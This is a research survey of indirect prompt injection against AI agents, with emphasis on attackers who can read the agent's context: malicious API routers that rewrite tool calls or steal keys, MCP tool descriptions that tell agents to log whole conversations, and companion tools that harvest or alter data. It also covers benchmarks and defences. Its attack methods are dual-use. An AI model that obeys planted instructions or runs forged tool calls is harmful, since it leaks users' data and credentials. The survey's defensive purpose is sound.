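# Attackers who can read an AI agent's full context

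## What the attacker can see, and what a blind test leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to search a mailbox, open a file or make a payment at a user's request. Because it reads strangers' writing, such as emails and web pages, a stranger can try to give it orders. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection and have proposed dozens of defences against it.

Most tests of those defences assume a blind attacker, who writes the hostile text without seeing the session in which the agent will read it. But an attacker who controls a tool the agent calls, a second agent working beside it, or a service that carries its traffic can read part or all of the model's context before writing that text. Most published success rates do not measure how much this access helps the attacker.

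### The agent loop and the attack on it

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual agent as a loop of six steps. The agent receives the developer's instructions and the user's request. It may fetch material from a knowledge base, and it may reason in writing about what to do. The model then produces a tool call, which contains a tool's name and the values to pass to it. The surrounding software runs the call and returns the result to the model, which begins another round. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer.

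The model's context is everything it receives when it chooses its next step: instructions, the user's request, tool results, memory and earlier messages. The context grows over a session, which is one continuous run for a user. An ordinary program takes in different kinds of input through separate interfaces, but an agent keeps them all in one sequence of text with markers between the parts, and the model reads the sequence as a whole. This arrangement doesn't force the model to treat a sentence in an email differently from a sentence written by the user.

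In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions, called the payload, into outside content that the agent will read, hoping that the model acts on them against the user's wishes. The user may never see the payload.

### Two benchmarks and their scores

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. This rate alone is a poor measure of a defence, because blocking every tool call reduces it to zero. Researchers therefore also report utility, the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes, both with and without an attack.

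*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name that most later work uses. Its first version has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings (an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank) and pairs them with attacker goals to make 629 security cases. The agent's tool calls change the state of the simulation, and a program then inspects that state to check whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's. The designers avoided using a language model as the judge because a payload that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

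AgentDojo's usual attack is a fixed message telling the agent to carry out the attacker's task before the user's. It succeeded in about 48% of cases against GPT-4o in 2024. Newer models resist it far better. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) tested it on the current version of the benchmark, which has 949 pairs of user task and attacker goal. The attack succeeded on 10.4% of the pairs against the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B, and on 4.1% of a 97-pair sample against Claude Haiku 5.5.

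The other benchmark, *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), is older and simpler. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Thirty of the instructions do direct harm, such as unlocking the user's front door, and 32 steal data. Each test begins after a tool has returned the hostile content, so the agent doesn't have to plan. A direct-harm attack succeeds if the agent's next action is the harmful call. Data theft succeeds only if the agent both fetches the data and sends it off. In the headline results, which exclude malformed outputs, GPT-4, prompted to act as an agent, followed the attacker's instruction 24% of the time, and 47% when a stock phrase demanding obedience preceded it.

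InjecAgent is a blind test. Each user request comes with a prepared tool response containing a placeholder, and the same 62 instructions fill every placeholder, so a review of a dentist may contain a demand to move money. AgentDojo is nearly the same. Debenedetti and colleagues describe an attack as a function that takes a goal and returns text, so the wording is blind. But the benchmark uses the tool calls required by the user's task to place payloads where the agent will read them.

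### Four scales

Papers tend to describe an attacker as "black-box" or "adaptive", and these words run together powers that vary separately. It helps to keep four scales apart:

- what the attacker sees of the session: nothing, a part, or all of it;
- what the attacker knows of the defence;
- what feedback the attacker gets after an attempt;
- what the attacker can write: one piece of content, the results of a tool, or any message.

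Published threat models differ widely in what the attacker can see. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on detecting injections, assumes an attacker who has the detector's source code and thresholds but lacks the secrets of the particular deployment, such as the operator's canary tokens (planted strings that reveal a leak). Such an attacker can know everything about the detector without knowing what the user asked the agent to do. *JevBreak* (2026) targets a model that classifies inputs, for instance by deciding which team should handle a complaint. The attacker's one extra power is to read the probabilities behind the model's decision, which show whether the latest edit to the payload helped.

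Two papers test adaptive attackers that they call black-box, but what the attackers can see differs sharply. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) test an attacker who does not know which defence is running or what the user has asked for, and who learns only how often a payload worked. Damianakis and Psounis also tell their attacker nothing about the defence, but they give it the user's task in advance and, after each attempt, a transcript of what the agent did. They call what the attacker can see "a central axis" of any threat model for prompt injection.

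Few other papers treat the attacker's view of the victim's live session as a separate variable. Wang and colleagues sorted 37 papers on attacks and found that 9 assume access to the model's internals and 28 do not. Their classification also records what signal the attacker works from and whether a person would notice the payload, but it has no separate column for whether the attacker can see the live session.

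*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) presents a framework for proving that an agent leaks no more under attack than it would anyway. The framework treats what the attacker can observe as a separate axis with three levels. At the first level, the attacker sees the messages the agent sends out. The second adds their timing, and the third adds the requests that a monitor refused. But the framework excludes any tool whose reply depends on the call, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. That attacker would read the query, which may contain the user's data, before choosing the reply, so the framework leaves out about the simplest kind of attacker who reads an agent's context.

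The table shows where four attackers would typically fall on the scales. Real deployments vary, especially in how much a tool or another agent can read.

| Attacker | Sees of the session | Knows of the defence | Feedback | Can write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of a web page | Nothing | What is public | Little: perhaps that a payment arrived | One piece of content |
| Compromised tool | A part: the calls it receives, sometimes more | What is public, plus hints from the calls | Later calls in the same session | Its own results |
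| Co-resident agent (one that shares a session, memory or message channel) | A part or all, depending on what the agents share | Often a good deal, if both run on the same software | The other agent's replies and actions | Messages and shared memory |
| Router (a service between the agent and its model provider) | All that passes to and from the model | Any defence that sits in the prompt; little of checks made elsewhere | The next request, which shows what the agent did | Any message, in either direction |

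A router can read the agent's full context and rewrite both the model's input and its reply. It can insert a tool call directly into the reply, so training the model to ignore planted instructions doesn't prevent this attack. A test that covers only injections would miss it.

### What sight of the context is worth

A blind attacker has only a goal, g, to work from, so its payload is f(g). An attacker who can read the context also has a view of it, V, so its payload is f(g, V).

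Now fix a defence, and let s(p, c) be the chance that payload p succeeds in context c. The blind attacker must choose one payload for whatever context turns up. The best possible result is therefore

max over p of [ the average of s(p, c) over all contexts ].

Ma and colleagues score payloads in just this way. Their attacker plants one text that many users' agents may read, and its score is the number of different requests under which it works. The context-reading attacker chooses after looking, and can reach

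the average over views V of { max over p of [ the average of s(p, c) over the contexts that fit V ] }.

An attacker who sees V can do at least as well as a blind attacker, because they can ignore V and send the best blind payload, or use V to do better. This assumes that both attackers have the same write access and number of attempts, and that the defence does not change because it detects the attacker reading V.

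Suppose half of all sessions concern bills and half concern calendars. One payload works 80% of the time in bill sessions and 10% in calendar sessions, another does the reverse, and a general-purpose payload works 40% of the time in both. A blind attacker can succeed at most 45% of the time, while an attacker who can tell the sessions apart can succeed 80% of the time. The gain from seeing the context is never negative, but it can be zero. It would be zero here if the general-purpose payload worked 80% of the time in both kinds of session, or if the defence stopped every payload.

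AgentDojo contains a rough real-world version of this. Debenedetti and colleagues compared four fixed phrasings of the same attack, then counted a case as broken if any of the four worked. This raised success by another 10% over the best single phrasing. Some of that gain is luck, since picking winners after the fact also counts chance successes, but the formula does predict a gain.

A measured success rate can still fall when the attacker sees more. An experiment tests one procedure for writing payloads, often a language model with instructions, on a limited set of cases, rather than the best possible f, and that procedure may use the extra information badly. In *ContextLure*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared payloads that cite a user's earlier conversation with a reference payload written without sight of it. Across AgentDojo, payloads that cited the conversation to make the request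 sound important did 1.4 points worse than the reference, while those that cited it to press for quick action did 14.9 points better. The reference also differed in tone, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of what the attacker saw from the effect of how the payload argued. The 1.4-point gap may also be noise.

Attackers given extra feedback can also do worse than those without it, and by a bigger margin. Against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 50.4% of the time and their own optimised payloads 34.7%. They attribute this to their rules, which forbid the optimiser to return any of the attacks it started from, including the fixed one. A real attacker could reuse the fixed attack. The fair figure for a better-informed attacker is therefore the better of the informed and uninformed results on each target, and a low success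 rate from one context-reading attack is weak evidence that seeing the context does not help.

### Paying the electricity bill

An example from *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows what an attacker can see. A user asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill. The request contains no amount or account number, so the agent has to find the bill and read both from it before calling the payment tool. *ARGUS* calls such a task context-dependent, meaning that the correct next action depends on what the agent reads along the way as well as on the request.

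Weng and colleagues also say that existing benchmarks, including AgentDojo, lack tasks of this kind, which seems too harsh. Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks in three of AgentDojo's four suites and found that 262 of 389 attack cases involve a request that leaves a detail, or the whole action, to outside content, such as a request to pay a bill stored in a file. Even a blind attacker does better on such requests. On an undefended GPT-4o-mini, the fixed attack worked in 43.3% of cases where the request spelled everything out, 63.9% where it left details open, and 87.5% of the 24 cases where it left the action itself open. Weng and colleagues have a stronger complaint about the payloads, which in the older benchmarks are unrelated to the surrounding task.

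A blind attacker who wants money and can place one message in the user's mailbox has to guess whether the agent will be paying anything at all. If the user wants a summary of the week's mail instead, a remark about an electricity account has no bearing on the work. The attacker also has to guess the supplier's name and the amount, and a sum far from the real bill may prompt the agent to check with the user. The timing is also a guess, and a note about a payment still to come makes no sense once the agent has paid.

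An attacker who can't see the context can avoid guessing by keeping the message general, but then it won't fit what surrounds it. AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al.) varied whether the payload used the user's name when addressing the agent. The attack succeeded 45.8% of the time with no name, 46.1% with the right name, and 23.2% with a wrong name. At those rates, an attacker would have to guess the name correctly nearly 99 times in 100 to do better than leaving it out. A name is a trivial detail, so the exact numbers should not be applied to payees and amounts. Still, the main benefit of seeing the context here was avoiding a wrong name, and a test that compares only correct guesses with generic text would miss that benefit.

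An attacker who can read the session has to guess much less. One who controls the tool that fetches bills can see that the agent has asked for the latest bill and can read the supplier and the sum from it, but may have to infer that a payment will follow. One who controls a router can see the user's own words, the bill, and the model's proposed payment at the moment the model proposes it. In the version that Weng and colleagues describe, the attacker adds a note to the bill asking for a second payment of the same amount as a service charge. The request uses the tool the task needs, repeats a familiar sum, and gives a plausible reason. An attacker in this position might also skip the instructions and change the account number instead.

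### Knowing the task beforehand and watching it live

A payload that fits the task does not show that the attacker read the session. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies injections along nine dimensions, one of which is whether the payload relates to the topic of the user's input. That dimension describes only the text, and the attacker could have matched the topic by reading the session, knowing the task in advance, or guessing well. Someone who sends out false electricity bills doesn't need to see any session, because the bill itself sets the topic.

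Many studies of context-aware payloads test what an attacker can do with prior knowledge. Weng and colleagues paid four heavy users of agents to write 320 cases, and the same person wrote the request, the surrounding material and the payload. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) gives its attacker the user's request and the agent's public role, then lets it insert one piece of text into one tool result. Damianakis and Psounis give the attacker the task and let it study transcripts of failed runs before it tries the same scenario again. Han and colleagues come closer to testing observation because their attacker reads a conversation before writing, but the researchers froze that conversation beforehand, so it does not continue while the attacker works.

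Tests that substitute prior knowledge for live observation can underestimate or overestimate a live attacker. Someone watching a session learns things that exist only at run time, such as that a transfer has just failed, and can wait for a suitable step, skip unpromising sessions, or try again later in the same session. People who write test cases can do none of this, but they have advantages that a live attacker lacks. The four writers could take their time and knew the scoring rule because they had written it. In its fullest sweep, AutoPI allows up to 529 attempts on each scenario, each in a fresh run.

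Damianakis and Psounis call their own setting "deliberately permissive" because an attacker in the wild rarely knows the deployment under attack. That is true of an attacker who writes a web page, but a router reads the user's task in the first request it forwards. An attacker who controls a router therefore normally knows the task, and for that attacker the setting is generous in the number of attempts it allows.

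## Measurements of routers that carry the whole conversation

Developers put a router in front of an agent so that one account covers many providers and another model can take over when the first fails. Resellers also offer lower prices or access from countries that a provider does not serve. To set up a router, the user only has to replace the provider's address with the router's.

### Two encrypted connections with a gap between them

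Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, describe what then happens to each request:

1. The agent opens an encrypted connection to the router. The user chose this address, so the certificate is valid and the agent has nothing to warn about.
2. The router decrypts the request and holds it as plain text. It can now read the user's messages, the tool descriptions, the tool results and any password or key that they contain.
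3. The router picks an account with a provider, attaches that account's key, opens a second encrypted connection and sends the request on.
4. The provider's reply comes back over the second connection. The router decrypts it, encrypts it again and passes it to the agent.

Both connections end at the router, so its operator can read this without having to break the encryption, unlike an eavesdropper on the network.

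The operator can also change the text as it passes through the router. A reply includes prose for the user and a tool call for the agent to run. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, point out that an agent connected directly to its provider can safely assume that the model wrote the tool call. The agent assumes the same when there is a router in between, and it runs any tool call that arrives in the right format. It can't tell a genuine reply from an altered one, because no signature ties the tool call to the model.

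Routers also form chains. A reseller may buy from an aggregator that buys from a larger router. The user chooses only the first router, but every router in the chain handles the conversation in plain text.

### A survey of 428 routers

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) looked for routers that abuse this position. They bought access to 28 paid routers from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

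Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, describes how the researchers opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, on command-line tasks such as installing packages and editing files. They executed every tool call the router returned and watched for network connections, changed files and unusual processes. As bait, they also sent working Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys and the private key of an Ethereum wallet through the routers.

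One paid router and eight free ones injected malicious code. Liu and colleagues counted a router only if it rewrote a tool call to use a command or software package that an attacker controlled. Seventeen free routers led to someone using a planted AWS key, and one free router drained the wallet, which held less than $50.

The rate is 3.6% for paid routers and 2.0% for free ones, but the paid figure comes from one case in 28, so the true rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 18%. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether paying helps. Stealing credentials was about twice as common as injecting code. It is also harder to detect, because a router that copies a key and forwards the traffic unchanged leaves no trace until somebody uses the key.

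Liu and colleagues sort what a router can do into two basic attacks and two refinements:

- **Payload injection:** the router rewrites a tool call after the model has produced it, for instance by changing the address from which a command downloads an installer.
- **Secret exfiltration:** the router alters nothing and keeps any credentials it finds.
- **Dependency-targeted injection:** the router swaps the name of a software package for a near-identical name that the attacker has registered. The download still comes from a trusted site.
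- **Conditional delivery:** the router behaves honestly until a condition holds, such as a certain tool name, keyword, kind of user, time of day or number of requests.

### Routers that wait

Two of the eight free routers that injected code did so only under certain conditions. One began injecting code after 50 requests. The other did so only when the agent seemed to be running commands without asking the user in a project written in Rust or Go.

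Counting requests doesn't require reading their contents, but the Rust and Go router had to read a session and identify it as suitable before acting.

This behaviour makes nine a lower bound for the sample. A test reveals a conditional router only if it meets the condition, so a ten-request test would miss a router that waits for fifty requests. If the tests met half of all the conditions in use, the two conditional routers they caught would imply about two more that they missed, but nobody knows the real fraction. The strict counting rule also makes nine a lower bound, because it excludes harmful changes that don't involve a malicious command or package, such as a different payee in a payment.

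### Other people's sessions

A router operator can also expose users by accident. Liu and colleagues leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators frequent. Strangers used the key to generate 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) with GPT-5.4, and the researchers could see more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They could not always tell whether the key had been taken by a router operator, an unrelated person or a longer chain of resellers.

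The researchers then set up decoy routers with weak security on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. Other operators built the decoys into their own routes. About two billion tokens passed through, along with 99 credentials and 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines. They could have injected commands into all 440 sessions. In 401 of them, the agent was already running commands without approval, so an attacker would only have needed to rewrite a command. The users had presumably never heard of the decoys, and they could not see that their traffic went through them.

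### From cheap routers to mainstream ones

Most of the 428 routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones use one of two open-source templates. Liu and colleagues did not test enterprise services or well-known aggregators such as OpenRouter, so the combined rate of 2.1% can't be used as an estimate for those services. A large company with contracts and a reputation has more to lose than an anonymous reseller, but it has the same technical power over the traffic.

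Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing mainstream routers in *What the Middleman Delivers*. In October 2026, they tested 20 routers that had English-language sites, took cards or PayPal, and offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Ten of the routers were cheaper than the official service. The researchers requested code and setup instructions in two rounds, 11 to 18 days apart, and found no confirmed injections in 3,332 replies.

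That is only mildly reassuring. If 2.1% of such routers injected code, as in the cheap sample, a group of 20 would still contain no offender about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues also tested with single requests, with no running agent, secrets or long history, and the Rust and Go router would have passed that test.

Four routers returned a total of 30 tool calls in response to requests that had switched tools off, and 24 of those calls came from one router. The official services returned none, and the routers returned none in the second round. Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. Three of them reported about 4,400 tokens for a short question that the official service counted as 36. Either hidden added instructions or false accounting would explain the difference. If the routers did add text, they were writing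 into the model's context as well as reading it.

### What agents do with a forged reply

Liu and colleagues sent altered tool calls through their own test router to four agent frameworks. None of the frameworks checked where the calls came from, and at least 99.6% of the calls arrived in a valid form. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) traced altered calls to the point where the agent acts on them in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*

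They recorded an agent's ordinary run on a programming task, replayed it, and altered one reply at a random turn. They used 400 malicious tool calls, written by hand, on three tasks, which makes 1,200 runs for each configuration. The alteration came in four levels of subtlety:

- **Substitution:** the router discards the model's reply and sends only the malicious call.
- **Appending:** the router keeps the reply and adds the malicious call.
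- **Polishing:** the router inserts the call and has a language model rewrite the prose to match.
- **Distribution alignment:** the router generates a new reply. It runs the model on the ordinary context and, in parallel, on a context that also contains the genuine reply, the malicious call and an instruction to steer towards it. It draws each token from a mixture of the two predictions, weighted 75% towards the steered one, so the text has no seam where an edit begins.

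Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the forged calls at any setting tested. That result was nearly guaranteed for agents set to approve everything, so the same result at stricter settings is more informative. Claude Code's planning mode is meant to be read-only, but it enforces this by instructing the model, and a forged call never passes through the model. Some agents have an automatic reviewer, but its messages travelled through the same router. Fu and colleagues didn't test the mode in which a person approves each step, so the result doesn't apply to an attentive user.

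They then added two checks that the router could not interfere with. An allowlist of permitted web domains and packages blocked 31% to 44% of the malicious calls. Language models that reviewed the calls over a direct connection blocked 39% to 64%, but 9% to 53% of the calls they blocked were harmless. Most of these models did worse against the subtler levels. But the allowlist's block rate also varied by 13 percentage points, even though it doesn't check prose, so better disguise may not explain the whole decline.

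This router made little use of the session it could read, since the researchers had written its tool calls beforehand. In one run, the agent was fixing a false alarm in a tool that checks database code when the router inserted a command to download and run a remote script. The agent ran the command, although it had nothing to do with the task. A router doesn't need to fit its tool calls to the task if the session runs them without approval.

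Fitting an edit to its context matters more when somebody checks the result. Luo and colleagues' router waited for the model to write a software patch, then changed one part of it. In a repair to Django, a framework for building websites, it changed one line so that the site stopped neutralising untrusted text, which let attackers run scripts in visitors' browsers. The tests still passed, and Claude Code reported a verified fix. Over 60 such runs, the code failed a hidden security check 69.0% of the time, compared with 10.5% in runs without tampering, and 51.7% of the patches passed their public tests. On a set of simpler programming problems, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the planted weakness. An attacker can hardly make an edit like this without seeing the patch.

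The same team measured how well defences against prompt injection work when the attacker controls a router. On AgentDojo with Claude Opus 4.6, the best conventional injection succeeded in 14.8% of cases and the router in 74.6%. The router still succeeded in about 52% of cases against defences that mark off outside content with delimiters or repeat the user's request after each tool result. CaMeL, which restricts what an agent may do, limited the router to 14.5%, but this rose to 50.1% when the researchers moved the forged action into the program that CaMeL executes. Comparing the router with conventional injection shows little about the value of reading the context, because a conventional injection has to persuade the model and the router does not.

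### Intercepting the web instead of the model

An attacker can also stand between the agent and the websites it visits. *Framework for Real-World OpenClaw Security Evaluation* (Zhao and Cui, 2026) presents ClawTrap, a tool that does this to OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent. ClawTrap can replace a whole page, lay a false window over a real page, or change details such as prices while the page loads. An attacker in this position sees which pages the agent requests and what they contain, but not the rest of the context.

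Here the model reads the altered material before anything happens, so it may notice the alteration. When asked what was on the BBC's site, GPT-5-mini summarised a forged page as news. GPT-5.4 noticed that the page was not the normal BBC homepage, suggested that something had rewritten the traffic, and proposed checking the BBC's news feed. When a false warning covered Google's homepage, GPT-5.4 and two other large models flagged it as injected, while the smaller GPT-5-nano described the page's structure and did not flag the warning.

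These are demonstrations, without success rates, and the researchers began with administrator access to the agent's machine.

### The LiteLLM compromise

A trustworthy operator can lose control of the router's software. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that many companies run themselves. Its package had over 95 million downloads a month, according to *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (Paganini, 2026). On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the versions were online for about 40 minutes, and the attackers are suspected of getting in with credentials stolen through Trivy, a security scanner. Users of the official Docker image, a ready-made installation, were not affected.

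The malicious code collected cloud credentials, server login keys, database passwords and environment variables, where gateways often keep their provider keys. One version ran when a program loaded the gateway, but Willison (2026) explains that the other only had to be installed.

It is less clear whether the attackers read conversations. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes the code as having access to every request and response on affected systems. That is plausible, since in both versions the attackers had altered the file that runs the gateway. LiteLLM's account lists stolen credentials but no stolen conversations. Paganini adds that the malware installed a lasting back door through which the attackers could send more code, so they could have started reading traffic later.

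In August 2026, LiteLLM disclosed a flaw in its gateway. Crosley reports that any authenticated user could make the gateway send its provider keys to a server of that user's choice. Exploiting the flaw didn't require a malicious release, but he cites no case of anyone doing so.

### Remedies at the router

Some remedies stop the router from reading, some stop it from tampering, and one only keeps a record.

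| Remedy | Stops reading? | Stops tampering? | Who has to adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate on tool calls | No | Obvious cases | User |
| Anomaly screening | No | Some cases, if the user acts on the alert | User |
| Log of requests and replies | No | No, it only records | User |
| Signed replies | No | Yes, for tool calls | Provider and user |
| Signing plus sealed messages | Yes, except routing details | Yes | Provider and user |
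| Hardware-protected router | Yes, except sizes, timing and usage | Yes | Router operator and user |

Liu and colleagues tested the first three on synthetic data. Their policy gate blocks commands that download from unlisted domains or install unlisted packages. It stopped all 1,000 malicious samples and wrongly blocked 1.0% of harmless commands. In a further test, an attacker who knew about the gate hosted the malicious file on a permitted domain or placed a script on the machine in advance, and got past the gate every time. This may partly explain why Fu and colleagues' allowlist was so much less effective. Many of their malicious calls edited files or ran local commands, which involve no domain or package to check.

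Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features. It flagged 89.0% of plain injections and about half of the package swaps and conditional attacks, but also 6.7% of harmless calls. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught 43.5% of the plain injections and almost none of the package swaps. Each log entry takes up about 1.26 kilobytes. The log lets a user work out after an attack which sessions and credentials passed through a router, but it records replies as they arrived, so the user can't prove that one was altered unless the provider also kept a copy.

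Signing deals with the cause. In the scheme that Luo and colleagues built, called sign-c, a component at the provider signs each tool call's name and arguments, and a small program beside the agent checks the signature before the agent acts. Honest routers often reorder fields or change spacing, which would break a signature over the raw text. Sign-c therefore first reduces the reply to a standard form that such changes leave alone. The signed record is

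b = ⟨ s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c)) ⟩,

where s is the session, t the turn, q the request, c the tool call, κ the reduction to standard form and H a hash, a short fingerprint of the data. The session and turn stop a router from replaying an old reply. A router might also strip the signature and pretend that the provider never signs, so the checking program must learn the provider's key and policy through a channel that the router doesn't control.

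Sign-c rejected every tampered reply in the team's tests and none of the 694 clean ones. It added about 3 milliseconds to a median model response of nearly 18 seconds. The tests did not cover replies that a router receives in pieces and reassembles.

If only the reply were signed, a router could add instructions to the request, and the model's reply to the altered request would still carry a valid signature. The record above therefore includes the request, but sign-c doesn't authenticate ordinary prose, which makes up most of a context. Its optional sealing layer gives stronger protection by encrypting the message body all the way from the user's machine to the provider's component, leaving only details such as the model's name readable. Unlike signing, this also prevents the theft of secrets. As of April 2026, Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls.

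AEGIS, a router by Xie and colleagues, works without the provider's help. It handles messages inside an enclave, a part of the processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The hardware issues a signed fingerprint of the program in the enclave, and the user's software sends the message only if that fingerprint matches the one for code that someone has audited. The operator's ordinary software still handles accounts and billing, and sees message sizes, timing and token counts. AEGIS blocked all four of Liu and colleagues' attack classes and added about 6 milliseconds per request.

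The guarantee depends on the hardware, and Xie and colleagues exclude attacks that extract secrets from the processor physically or through side effects such as timing. It also depends on operators choosing to install such a router. A dishonest operator won't, but users can refuse to send anything to a router that lacks the fingerprint.

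## Studies of tools, plugins and fellow agents that read the session

A tool needs to see far less of the conversation than a router does. A weather service needs a city and a date, not the email in which the user mentioned the trip. Whether it also receives the email depends on the rules for connecting tools to agents and on what the model puts in the request.

### What a tool may see under MCP

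The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. The host is the application that runs the agent, and a server is a program that offers tools to the host. MCP's architecture page includes the design principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The host keeps the full history, gives each server only the context it needs, and controls what passes between servers.

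The revision of July 28, 2026 kept this principle but changed how information reaches a server. In earlier versions, a server could use a feature called Sampling to ask the host to run the model on its behalf, and could ask for the prompt to include context from every connected server. The server got back only the model's answer, but an answer can repeat what was in the prompt. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) lists the option to request other servers' context as deprecated in November 2025, and Sampling as a whole in July 2026. Neither can be removed from the standard before July 28, 2027, so some hosts may support them until then.

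A server can still ask the user for a missing detail during a call. Each call also includes the name and version of the software making it, which could help an attacker guess the agent's defences.

The largest change is that the new version has no session identifier, which used to link a user's calls to a server outside the model's view. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, can instead issue a handle, a string that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) says in its release announcement that this works better than hidden session state because the model can see the handle and carry it from tool to tool.

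An attacker who reads the conversation can also see the handle. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that anyone who can read or insert the string can exploit it, and recommends that servers validate handles on every request. Kale, a practitioner, argues from the design and does not measure an attack. The warning would not apply to a server that checks who is presenting the handle.

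These rules leave a large gap because the model writes the arguments of each tool call. A host can withhold the conversation history from a server and still forward a call into which the model has copied half of it. The previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), required hosts to get the user's explicit consent before exposing user data to a server. But many interfaces show only a summary of the action, so users can approve a call without knowing what data it sends.

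Tools that run on the user's own machine can also get information from the agent's files. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) explain in *MalTool* that such a tool normally can't see the user's request or the agent's earlier steps unless the model passes them along. But it inherits the agent's access to files, where agents often store their memory, reference documents and passwords. The team used coding models to write 1,300 malicious tools with 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, for an average of one to three cents per tool with the commercial models. Existing scanners missed many of the malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones.

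### Asking the model for the conversation

Every tool comes with a description, which the host loads into the context to indicate when the model should use the tool. Whoever writes a description can therefore put text into the context before the user types anything.

In April 2025, the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated an attack in *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history*. A malicious tool's description instructs the model to send the entire conversation to the tool once a common phrase such as "thank you" appears. This delays the attack until there is a conversation to collect. An attacker could instead use a pattern that looks like a bank account number as the trigger. The demonstration had no victims, and the article reports no success rate.

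Eighteen months later, *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reported measurements of an attack by someone who runs one of several MCP servers that a user has enabled. At first, the attacker knows their own tools but not the user's request, the system prompt or anything that other servers return. They add an instruction to one tool's description telling the agent to call a logging tool after it finishes its legitimate calls. That extra call should contain the user's request, the name of the last server used, that server's response and the answer the agent is about to give.

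The instruction has four parts: when to make the call, which tool to call, a reason such as compliance, and a statement that the step is mandatory. On GitHub tasks with GPT-4o, an instruction that only named the tool worked in 12.4% of runs, and the best version with all four parts worked in 66.8%. Timing mattered most. The best three-part version without it worked in 34.3% of runs, compared with 57.6% and 62.4% for the two that included it.

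The main experiment used 555 requests, five servers and four models. GPT-5 could not form valid calls on two of the servers, which left 18 pairs of model and server. Across these pairs, the extra call occurred in 62.6% to 100% of runs. When it did, 77% to 96% of the four fields were correct. In 16 pairs, the agent's completion rate on the user's task changed by less than 7 percentage points, so a user who judged by results would usually notice nothing. In the other two pairs, both with GPT-5, the completion rate fell by 21.5 points on the GitHub tasks and 18.4 points on the map tasks.

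Claude Sonnet 4 made the call in nearly every run, even when the researchers replaced their template with a plainer request. All four models are more than a year old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The attack also worked in two commercial applications, Cursor with GPT-5.1 and Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but each was a single demonstration.

This attacker receives the log only after the last legitimate call, when a payment or a file edit has already happened. But the logging tool can return text, which enters the context before the agent answers, and the user may then ask for something else. The attacker could tailor that text to everything in the log. Hu and colleagues measured only how often a blind attacker can gain this view of the session, not what the attacker can do with it.

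### Tools that offer to help other tools

An instruction to log everything looks suspicious to anyone who reads the tool's description. In *Les Dissonances*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Li, Cui and colleagues got similar data from agents by offering a useful service.

In one example, a tool finds financial news but accepts only a company's stock symbol. The researchers added a second tool, described as converting company names into symbols. The agent called it first, even though the model could have supplied the symbols itself. Other malicious tools were described as checking the format of a tool's input or validating its output. In each case, the agent calls the malicious tool just before or just after a popular one.

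A malicious tool can harvest data from the agent's context by declaring an argument for the data, with a plausible reason for needing it. One tool, described as checking a location before an airport search, also requested the user's current address, supposedly to catch a mismatch. The agent supplied the address whenever it was in the context. A malicious tool can also pollute data by changing it before passing it on. One demonstration tool took the stock prices another tool returned and raised them by 10%.

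The polluting code can run on the attacker's server, where nobody inspecting the tool will find it. In a demonstration with YouTube searches, the server replaced any search terms that mentioned a certain political candidate with a search for a scandal, and returned all others unchanged. This attacker sees only one query, but can use it to choose when to act and what to write.

Li and colleagues built an automatic scanner called Chord to find out how many real tools such a companion could attach to. For each target tool, Chord generates a malicious companion, gives both to a test agent and runs five tasks with the companion placed before the target and five with it placed after. They collected 281 tools from the public repositories of LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular kits for building agents, and managed to set up 66 of them. They counted a target as susceptible if the attack worked at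 least once.

| | LangChain (37 tools) | LlamaIndex (29 tools) | All 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion entered the sequence | 27 | 23 | 50 |
| Companion harvested data | 27 | 21 | 48 |
| Companion polluted data | 22 | 23 | 45 |

A tool counted as susceptible if harvesting succeeded even once in ten tries, but the success rate was usually much higher. Among the susceptible LangChain tools, the median success rate was 100% when the companion came first and 30% when it came second. For LlamaIndex, the medians were 80% and 60%.
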